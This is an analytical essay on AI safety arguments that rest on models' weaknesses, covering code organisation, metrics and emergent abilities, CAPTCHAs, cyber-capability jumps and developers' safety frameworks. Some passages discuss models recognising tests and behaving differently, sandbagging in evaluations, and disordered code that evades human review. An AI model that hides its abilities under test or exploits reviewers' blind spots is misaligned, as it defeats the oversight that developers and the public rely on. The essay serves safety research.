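Rewriting a program takes more computation than extending it. Suppose adding one feature takes one unit of computation, and rewriting a program with *k* features takes *k* units. Extending a program through eight features takes 8 units, while rewriting it each time takes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 units, or 4.5 times as much. Over 50 features, the ratio is about 25. An agent that rewrote the program only at every tenth feature, and extended it otherwise, would use 195 units over 50 features instead of 50, about four times as much. If the price of compute falls as fast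 as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that plan would cost about as much next year as extending the program without rewrites costs today. The real difference would be smaller, because extending disordered code takes more computation than extending clean code.

Rewriting is also difficult because a program in use accumulates behaviour that nobody wrote down, and its replacement has to read the data that the old one stored. In Dente and colleagues' tests, agents made the most errors in code for reading and writing stored data. But an agent can easily check the new program against the old one by giving both the same input and comparing the results. METR's list of projects on which agents do well includes reimplementation, which is close to this task.

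Rewriting probably defeats the safeguard for small and medium-sized programs. This is less certain for a large program with many users and years of stored data, because a small difference in behaviour could damage the data or break other software. A developer could test this by giving agents a poorly organized program and letting them choose between extending and replacing it. Experiments that require the agent to continue with its old code can't test this.

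### Order from people and other tools

People who want to cause harm can supply the organization that the model lacks. A competent programmer could divide a project into parts, decide how they fit together and have the model write each one. The weakness would then protect only against people who couldn't do this, and even they could partly make up for it by asking the model for cleaner code.

Agents rarely have to write a program from scratch, because they can build on open-source software that people have already organised. Recent models' changes to such software often meet Senior SWE-Bench's design standard. An agent can also use a refactoring tool or ask another model to review its design.

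This is a problem for any inability argument about a single model. Clymer and colleagues want developers to assess the whole collection of models, software and people, including how its parts could interact to cause harm. For example, a person who can design a program but can't write it might be able to build it with the help of a model that can write programs but can't design them.

The table applies these points to four harms. Its entries are judgements from the evidence above, not measurements.

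| Harm | Needs code that lasts for months? | Who or what could supply order? | Protection from poor structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses a model to exploit a software flaw | Rarely | The attacker, but the task needs little | Almost none |
| A person uses a model to run a fraud for a year | Sometimes | The fraudster, better prompts, ready-made software | Little |
| A company's models speed up its AI research | Yes | The company's engineers and existing programs | Little |
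| A model carries out a long project with no human help | Often | The model itself and its tools | Some, for large programs |

The case where a model's weakness gives some protection is also the hardest to test, because a realistic trial would take months and the next model generation might arrive before the trial ended.

### Code that is harder to review

Writing badly organised code can also make a model more dangerous, because people find such code harder to check. In the forge problem, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and a reviewer who has read six may skim the last and miss a line that differs.

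This matters to safety because developers use code review as a safeguard. Anthropic's risk report lists reviews of pull requests among the measures that can block harmful actions inside the company, and Barrett and colleagues' trial safety case also depends on checking the agent's code. The same weakness that would support a claim that the model can't do harm therefore undermines a claim that people would catch the harm. An accidental bug in a hospital's software is also just as dangerous as a deliberate one if reviewers miss it.

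Disorder may slow the model as well as the reviewers, leaving them fewer faults to find and more time for each. The net effect depends on whether the drop in changes outweighs the rise in the share of harmful ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a model makes 10,000 changes a year, 1% of them are harmful, and reviewers miss 10% of the harmful ones. Ten harmful changes get through. If disorder halves the number of changes but raises the share that reviewers miss to 30%, 15 get through.

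The measured slowdown is smaller than that. If disorder cut a model's output by 29%, as in Patel and colleagues' worst case, the benefit would disappear if the share of harmful changes that reviewers miss rose from 10% to about 14%. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Orlanski and colleagues measured how much more reviewers miss in disordered code. Researchers could find out by putting the same known faults into tidy and disordered versions of a program and counting how many reviewers find in each.

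Even without that experiment, the safeguard is likely to become less worthwhile. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments. A developer who does so no longer benefits from the model's poorly structured code as evidence of inability, but its reviewers still have to read that code.

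## Whether a weakness ends with warning

A developer whose safeguard relies on a model's weakness can replace the safeguard in time only if someone notices that the weakness is ending. Whether anyone notices depends on the test as much as on the model, because the same improvement can look gradual on one test and sudden on another.

### How a flat score can hide progress

Suppose a harmful project takes 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the project in about 0.5% of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step it will finish 61% of them, and at 99.9% it will finish 95%. Most of the increase in danger comes between 90% and 99%, where a test of single steps would show only a modest improvement.

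In the next table, an imaginary developer halves its models' error rate with each release.

| Release | Errors per step (%) | Projects finished (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.001 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 7.7 |
| D | 2.5 | 28 |
| E | 1.25 | 53 |

A tester who gives each release 20 attempts at the whole project will almost certainly see no successes from A and probably none from B. Release C has a one in five chance of scoring zero. The tester could record three zeros and then see release D succeed five or six times. A tester who counted errors per step would have seen steady progress all along and could have predicted D's result.

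Counting completed steps gives less warning when one step is much harder than the others. A model that does 49 steps perfectly and the last one 2% of the time will finish only 2% of its attempts, although it gets 98% of all steps right. If a new tool solves the last step, or a person does it for the model, the success rate rises from 2% to 100%, while the share of steps done correctly rises by only two points. So a tester needs to know which steps fail as well as how many.

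The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never fixes one. A model that fixes half of its mistakes does as well as the next release in the table would if it fixed none. Better self-checking can therefore end a weakness even if the model makes as many mistakes as before.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities really appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They pointed to tasks on which models had scored no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models was not enough to predict such abilities. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the safety concern that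 larger models could acquire dangerous abilities without warning.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps might be a "mirage". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will get the whole answer right only 8% of the time. At 95% per digit, it will score 77%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), performance improves gradually and predictably with scale on smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token.

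*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces the argument to two formulas. A hidden score rises smoothly with scale *s*:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

The benchmark, however, scores a model 1 if *z* is above a threshold *τ* and 0 otherwise. If four models have hidden scores of 30, 40, 50 and 60 and the threshold is 55, their benchmark results are 0, 0, 0 and 1, even though the hidden score rises by the same 10 points each time.

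Later experiments suggest that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it measured two smoother metrics: the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, an error measure that equals 0.75 when a model gives four options equal probability. All three metrics began to improve at about the same point, once the model's pre-training loss (its error in predicting its training text) had fallen below a certain level.

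Chance in training may also produce jumps in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random seed used to train them. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure. If larger models land in the better cluster more often, the average over many training runs will rise smoothly with size. But a developer usually trains its largest model only once, so it would see the skill as either present or absent.

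*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a true threshold in a toy retrieval task, which a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The threshold exists whichever metric is used. This is weaker evidence about the models people use, because they can often make up for missing layers by writing out their reasoning.

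Even researchers who doubt that abilities emerge suddenly have found it hard to forecast scores on particular tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts these scores with pre-training loss, which developers can predict well from scale. One likely reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. In the invented Memo Trap example, the right word became more likely, but the probability of the familiar ending rose more. A forecaster would have to predict both probabilities, and on close questions a small mistake in either would reverse the result.

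### What the "mirage" reply leaves open

If the 2023 reply is correct about a task, the ability was growing before the score moved, and a finer measure could have revealed that growth earlier. This should reassure a developer that has such a measure and uses it on its own models.

Gradual progress on a finer metric is less reassuring about harm, because many harms occur only when every step succeeds, which is what the harsh metric measures. A thief who completes 49 of the 50 steps in a break-in steals nothing. If models go from finishing almost no break-ins to finishing most of them, that jump matters to the victims even if the reliability of each step improved smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether such an ability should still count as emergent when a finer metric shows gradual progress. Anyone making a safety case can leave that question open, but has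 to state which metric tracks the harm.

The researchers who smoothed the curves also had two advantages over a forecaster. They had an answer key, which let them compute the probability of the right answer, and results from both sides of the jump. Nobody has an answer key for a year-long fraud. And before the jump, a forecaster who could see hidden scores of 30, 40 and 50 would know that the model was improving, but not whether the threshold was 55 or 95.

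Even if performance improves smoothly with training compute, users can see a sudden change, because a developer can multiply its compute in a few months. A better harness can also raise scores without any change in scale, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### What a record of no successes proves

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%.

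| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, and none of the three Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 4.7 completed one from start to finish. If we treat the problems as independent samples of such work, each model's true success rate could still have been about 8%. Whether 8% is dangerous depends on what happens after a failure. Someone who can try 50 times without penalty would have a 98% chance of at least one success, while someone whose first failure would expose them would have only an 8% chance.

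Repeated attempts at the same problem provide less evidence than attempts at different problems. If the 36 failures came from four tries at each of nine problems, and a model that fails a problem once tends to keep failing it, the evidence is closer to nine attempts than to 36. The bound then rises to about 28%. The bound also applies only to the prompts and harness that the tester used.

### Why five models are too few for a trend

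Some claims that a weakness persists rest on a success rate that stays flat across releases, rather than one that stays at zero. In this invented example, the true success rate rises by two points with each release.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Release 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate (%) | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Measured rate (%) | 44 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 45 |

No measurement is off by more than five points, the typical chance error on a 100-question test when a model gets about half the questions right. Even so, the best straight line through the measured rates rises by only 0.3 points per release, so most readers would call the rates flat.

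With errors of that size, the slope of a line fitted to five evenly spaced releases has a standard error of about 1.6 points per release. A measured slope of zero is therefore compatible with a true rise of three points per release, or 12 points from the first to the fifth. METR's approval rates also came from five models and have the same problem.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of two points per release, a tester would need either nine releases or about five times as many questions. At one release every two months, waiting for the ninth takes 16 months. Adding questions is usually better, although it doesn't correct for changes in prompts or harnesses between releases. Even a precisely fitted straight line can't rule out a later change of direction, such as the one in U-shaped scaling.

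### CAPTCHAs, a safeguard that relied on a weakness

For more than two decades, websites have relied on a machine weakness by using CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as reading distorted letters that visitors must solve to prove they are human. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, set out the reasoning behind these tests. One of its examples was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at MIT and Carnegie Mellon wrote programs to vote for their own schools, and MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Free email services had a more serious problem because programs were signing up for thousands of accounts every minute.

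Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove that a program is unable to pass a test that people can pass, since the human brain is itself a kind of program that passes it. So they defined a hard problem as one that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard. They compared this to cryptography, which relies on a shared belief that certain calculations are impractical. They also acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

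They nevertheless called the arrangement "win-win". Websites could tell people from machines until a program passed the test, and a pass would mean that somebody had solved a useful AI problem. They thought that stating a problem precisely and publicising it would speed up its solution, as had happened with chess. Most people who base a safety argument on a model's inability would not welcome a quick end to the weakness.

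Two features of CAPTCHAs made it easier for websites to cope if programs learned to solve them. First, a new program could not undo the protection a test had already given, so a website could switch to another kind of puzzle. Encryption lacks this advantage, because someone who breaks a code can read old messages. Second, a website could widen a small gap between people and programs by repeating the test. If the best program passes 10% of the time, it passes twice in a row only 1% of the time.

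Repeating puzzles becomes impractical once programs are good at them. Suppose people solve 95% of puzzles and a program solves 80%. A website could set 50 puzzles and require 45 correct answers, which would admit 96% of people and only 5% of the program's attempts. But few people would solve 50 puzzles to open an email account.

Von Ahn and colleagues report in the same paper that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. So the weakness was disappearing by the time the formal case for relying on it came out.

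### How machines caught up with the tests

The later results come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. *Video CAPTCHAs* cites success rates of up to 60% against Microsoft's Hotmail CAPTCHA. According to Tech Monitor, a Google algorithm solved the company's own distorted-text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy in 2014. Google had developed the algorithm to read addresses in Street View photographs, so a website that monitored only attempts to beat CAPTCHAs would have missed this research.

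By 2023, programs were also at least as good as people at several newer kinds of CAPTCHA. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) compared the accuracy of 1,400 people on 14,000 puzzles with the best published results for programs.

| Test | People (%) | Programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84 | 99.8 |
| reCAPTCHA, click a box | 71–85 | 100 |
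| reCAPTCHA, choose images | 81 | 85 |
| hCAPTCHA, choose images | 71–81 | 98 |

The programs' scores come from earlier papers that used different puzzles. The figures for people on distorted text measure how often participants agreed with each other, and they rise to between 73% and 93% when capitalization is ignored. Even so, the old claim that only people could solve such puzzles was clearly no longer true.

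General-purpose models can now pass many of the tests without any special program. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle in June 2026. Four leading models solved every text puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, averaged 90%, but 62% on harder versions. When the test also checked whether the model's actions fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle, Opus 4.6 dropped to 24%, and the best average was 45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

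Results for one model were of little use in predicting those of closely related models. On a puzzle that involves restoring a picture from its tiles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.5%. Testing only Sonnet 4.6 would not have revealed that Anthropic already had a model that could solve the puzzle.

Designers can still find puzzles that favour people. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes a set from February that people passed 98.8% of the time and agents mostly failed. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies. Like ARC-AGI, CAPTCHAs have kept their name while the weakness they rely on has changed several times.

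### Why websites kept using them

Distorted text remained in use long after Google's result. For their 2023 study, Searles and colleagues inspected 200 of the most popular websites and found distorted text on 14 and Google's reCAPTCHA service on 68.

This was because the tests had become a cost for attackers. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) described a market that sold both automated solving and the labour of people paid to solve puzzles. They concluded that the tests should be judged in economic terms. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010) quotes their view that a CAPTCHA "adds friction to the attacker's business model" and so limits how often a website needs heavier defences. They expected CAPTCHAs to do this less efficiently over time.

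Suppose a spammer earns a tenth of a cent from each fake account, and getting past the puzzle costs a fifth of a cent (both figures are invented). The spammer will give up, even if a program can solve the puzzle every time. But that cost would not deter someone planning a single theft of a million dollars. Friction of this kind can reduce frequent abuse that earns little each time, but it is almost useless against the rare and severe harms that most AI safety cases address.

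Websites also stopped depending on the puzzle alone. Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014) reports that Google said after its 2014 result that it already used several clues, not just the typed text, to judge whether a user was human.

Keeping a weakened safeguard burdens ordinary users. In a study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants quit a series of these puzzles before the end, although they were being paid to finish.

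The CAPTCHA precedent is encouraging because websites had more than ten years between the first serious results in solving the puzzles by computer and near-perfect ones, and could change the puzzle at any time. But the "win-win" argument, that breaking a CAPTCHA at least solves a useful AI problem, doesn't carry over well to dangerous abilities. Reading distorted text is useful and does little damage. When the weakness is an inability to break into computers, overcoming it is much the same as creating the harm, though defenders can use the new ability too.

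### A jump in the ability to exploit software flaws

A recent case in computer security came with much less warning. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview's ability to exploit known software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Anyone planning by the trend would have expected this level of ability in November rather than April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

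The jump was hard to see even after the announcement. Scores were close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, so those benchmarks could not show a large difference. Some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became clear only when testers ran the April version on newer and harder benchmarks.

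Small samples added to the difficulty. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every earlier model in none. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. If an earlier model had been just as good as Mythos Preview, and the two had succeeded three times in total, Mythos Preview would have had all three successes by chance about one time in ten. The comparison is convincing only because several earlier models failed every attempt.

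According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute had also shortened its estimate of how long AI systems' cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. This raised expected annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

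Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputes that the model broke the trend. His *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the result is unsurprising given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to train larger models, though he considers that renewed ability effectively a break. If he is right, a chart of capability against model size would have looked smoother than Epoch AI's chart against time. But only people who knew how large the next model would be could have used it to predict the result, and developers seldom publish a model's size in advance.

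Even in June, nobody could say whether there had been a jump in the related skill of finding unknown flaws. Epoch AI found no benchmark for this skill on which models still had much room to improve. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one flaw, of low severity, in curl, a heavily checked open-source program. Earlier models may already have been able to find most of what Mythos Preview found, in which case this weakness had ended before anyone recorded it.

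### When models suspect a test

All these forms of warning assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test may not. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

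Anthropic measures how often its models are aware of being tested, counting only transcripts in which internal signs of this awareness are connected to a choice the model makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the results as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on the models' behaviour. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount a reassuring result. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes.

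These figures concern how models choose to act, so they are most relevant to tests of behaviour. In tests of ability, a success is still good evidence even if the model suspected it was being tested, but a failure is harder to interpret.

### Which endings people could see coming

The cases differ in how much notice they gave, and in who was in a position to receive it.

| Weakness | Notice before it ended | Who could see it | Most informative measure |
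|---|---|---|---|
| Reading distorted text | More than ten years | Anyone who followed the research | Share of puzzles solved |
| Long software tasks | About two years | The public | Length of task a model can finish |
| Exploiting software flaws | Steady rise, then a jump of about seven months | Anthropic first, others after the announcement | Harder benchmarks with room at the top |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Six months at most | People who tried a better harness | Levels completed with that harness |
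| Judging bets by their odds (Hindsight Neglect) | None from GPT-3's scores, which were falling | Researchers with access to PaLM | Results from a larger model |

Warning came earliest where partial success could be measured. One example is the length of software tasks a model can complete. Going from four-minute tasks to one-hour tasks is clear progress, even if the model still fails at everything that takes a day.

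There was usually some reason to expect a weakness to end eventually, but the date was much harder to predict. Von Ahn and colleagues expected the end in 2003, and the AI Security Institute had tracked improving cyber skills since 2023, as it notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Being a year late hardly mattered for websites, because it meant more spam and some fake accounts, but the same error would be unacceptable in a safety case about attacks on critical infrastructure.

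There will probably be less warning than the record suggests. Researchers publish their results, but people who profit from beating a safeguard have reason not to, so a weakness may have ended before the first published success. The first people who can notice that a new model lacks the weakness are the developer's staff and any outside testers given access before release. A company that relies on a weakness in another firm's models usually has no such access, so its first warning may come on the day the new model is released.

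## Conditions for relying on a weakness for a limited time

Under the limited-use view, a developer prepares for short warning by deciding in advance when it will stop relying on a weakness and what will replace it. The developer would have to know why the weakness exists, keep a margin between the model's ability and the dangerous level, test with strong elicitation, and track a finer measure that changes before the main one. It would also have to set an expiry date for the reliance and have a replacement safeguard ready. The leading developers' safety frameworks, their own published rules for handling dangerous abilities, meet some of these conditions.

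### What the frameworks require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. A model that reaches none of these levels counts as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to such harm. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the argument that a model won't carry out catastrophic sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

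OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that the models' "own limitations" had until then given the company confidence to release them, and predicts that the company will soon need safeguards instead. Its two thresholds are High, for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of threat.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
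|---|---|---|---|
| When it assesses risk again | Every 3–6 months, and for models that are significantly more capable or risky | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after major gains in ability | Before each release the framework covers |
| Early warning | No fixed buffer | An alert threshold below each critical level | Safety margins of unstated size |
| Elicitation | "Significant effort" to investigate risks | Suitable harnesses, test-time compute and other aids | One round counts only as a lower bound on ability |
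| After a model crosses a threshold | Planned mitigations, with no guarantee for the most advanced models | A response plan, usually with mitigations | Safeguards before release at High, and a halt at Critical until the company has specified safeguards |

Many companies' rules are less complete. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine policies had rules on how often to test and only seven had rules on elicitation.

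### A known cause and a hard test

The cause of a weakness determines which events should end a developer's reliance on it. If the cause is the model's architecture, the safety argument should lapse when the model gets new tools or more room to reason. If training never rewarded the missing skill, the argument should lapse with the next release, even if that release looks similar on other tests. OpenAI could record such events in its written justification for a release, which already includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. Anthropic's list of required contents for a risk report includes evidence about a model's abilities, but not an explanation of why an ability is missing.

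A model can fail a test because of poor elicitation rather than inability, so anyone who claims that it lacks an ability should have to prove it. OpenAI has followed this principle by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. If a model might be deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), OpenAI calls for either a method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

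Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a dangerous ability than the company puts into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff, so it also uses its own progress at speeding up research as evidence. This is reasonable for AI research but would not work for fraud or hacking.

Until October 2024, Anthropic had a numerical rule for elicitation effort, with 1% of compute as an example. It then required itself to match the effort it expected from adversaries. The new standard is better in principle, because 1% could be far too little for some abilities, but outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has met it. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case is easier to check. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and harnesses, plus further training with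 over 10% of the compute used in pre-training. Once improvements exceed these allowances, the developer must write a new safety case.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a harm requires a model that can complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about four working weeks (an invented danger level). Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks in about March 2026. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, according to Anthropic, compared with every seven months earlier. If it keeps doubling at a steady pace, the margin is

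months left = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ present level)

Models need about 3.74 doublings to go from 12 hours to the danger level of 160 hours. That takes about 15 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 26 if each takes seven, counted from when the model reaches 12 hours. On the faster trend, a developer who wrote a safety case in December 2026 would have only about six of the 15 months left.

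The danger level is also a guess, because nobody has measured how capable a model must be to cause a harm that hasn't happened. A person could divide a 160-hour project into parts and give the model only 40-hour pieces. Or the harm might require work that is harder to check than software, so a model with a 160-hour horizon on software tasks would still fail.

| Danger level | Margin, doubling every four months | Margin, doubling every seven months |
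|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 7 months | 12 months |
| 80 hours | 11 months | 19 months |
| 160 hours | 15 months | 26 months |
| 320 hours | 19 months | 33 months |

If the true danger level is half the estimate, the margin shrinks by one doubling time. The present level is also uncertain. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. On the faster trend, 13 months would remain if the true figure was 16 hours, and nine months if it was 32.

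A jump ahead of the trend uses up part of the margin at once. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. A jump of that size in task length would raise it from 12 hours to about 40, leaving eight months of the original 15-month margin. If the next test were six months away, the developer would discover the jump with two months of the margin left.

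New models prompt Anthropic's extra reviews, so the reviews would shorten that delay if the jump came with a new model. They are less likely to catch a jump that comes from a better harness for a model already in use.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. In this example, with six months between assessments and a four-month doubling time, the alert threshold would have to be about 57 hours. To also allow for a jump equal to seven months of progress, it would have to be about 17 hours, barely above what Mythos Preview could already do.

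A developer may find such an early alert inconvenient. Google DeepMind's response plan can include changing the alert threshold if the model's abilities remain distant from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company remove a warning at its own discretion. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its earlier example of a sixfold buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. But a developer needs a larger buffer when it knows less about the critical level.

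### A measure that moves first

A finer measure helps only if it changes well before the model becomes dangerous. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level for improving AI systems. The leading sign is an AI research agent that outperforms human scientists. The lagging sign is that the model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months, so the company would see it only after months of accelerated progress. Even the leading sign comes late for a safety argument that relies on models being bad at research.

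Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a different problem, which is that a temporary shortage can hide the effect of automation. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July 2026, the company clarified that the second test requires progress to speed up overall. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. The overall pace would not change, so the second test would not be met unless Anthropic expected the shortage to end. Once the shortage ended, the pace would double.

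Anthropic designed the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and says the threshold has been difficult to define. It suggests that earlier thresholds, which are easier to measure, might be sensible. One candidate is the share of research tasks that models complete without correction, which could rise steadily even while a chip shortage slowed overall progress.

### An expiry date and a replacement

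An expiry date is stricter than a retest date. A model usually stays in use when a retest is late, but when its safety argument expires, permission to use the model should end unless somebody renews it. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, but its policy has no rule that permission lapses if a report is late or inconclusive. A complete rule would combine a date with a list of events, such as a new release or a much better harness, and the argument would expire at whichever came first.

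The replacement has to be ready by then. Anthropic already has protections against people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it doesn't need to rely on the models' ignorance. But Google DeepMind says it may choose the specific mitigations for a model only once the model reaches one of its capability levels, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified safeguards for its Critical level, so its framework required it to halt development if a model reached that level. A developer can always be ready to halt, because halting requires no research, but it is expensive and doesn't affect copies of the model that other people hold.

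OpenAI had to replace a safeguard of this kind in August 2026. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced that after a few days of tests it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

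OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning and did part of the work on the new safeguards in that time. It could do this because it discovered the ability before the public had access to the model. If users had discovered the ability by building a better harness for a released model, OpenAI would have had to build the new safeguards while the model was in use.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

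A developer might accept an uncertain inability argument because a second safeguard is in place. If each safeguard fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If both depend on the same weakness, they can fail together up to 5% of the time, which is 20 times as often.

Even a small overlap between two safeguards can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing, including a 1% chance that the model has lost a weakness that both need in order to work. If their other failures are independent, both fail together about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

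Overlap is likely when a developer combines an inability argument with controls, because controls also rely on a weakness. If a new release were much better at planning, it might become able both to cause the harm and to defeat the controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce each other, and predicts that AI models will soon do most security work. If the same family of models supported all three safeguards, a flaw common to the family could weaken them together.

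A developer can check whether safeguards overlap by listing which new model ability would defeat each one. If the same ability would defeat two safeguards, the safety case should count them as one for that threat. The replacement safeguard needs the same check, because it will also fail if it depends on the expiring weakness.

### Whether commercial pressure moves the date

A developer that sets its own expiry date can also postpone it. Renewing the safety argument costs little, while withdrawing a model loses revenue and helps competitors. The people who decide also work for the developer. Critics of the limited-use view can therefore object that developers will postpone expiry dates exactly when those dates matter.

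Anthropic's record gives this objection some support. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of ability. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead.

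In October 2024, Anthropic had also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic gave public reasons for both changes and did not ignore an expiry date in either case. But a company that can rewrite its own rules can always extend a deadline it would otherwise miss.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

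The best reply is that developers do sometimes make large sacrifices, and that a public date makes any delay visible. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted Astra's cybersecurity abilities, while acknowledging that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

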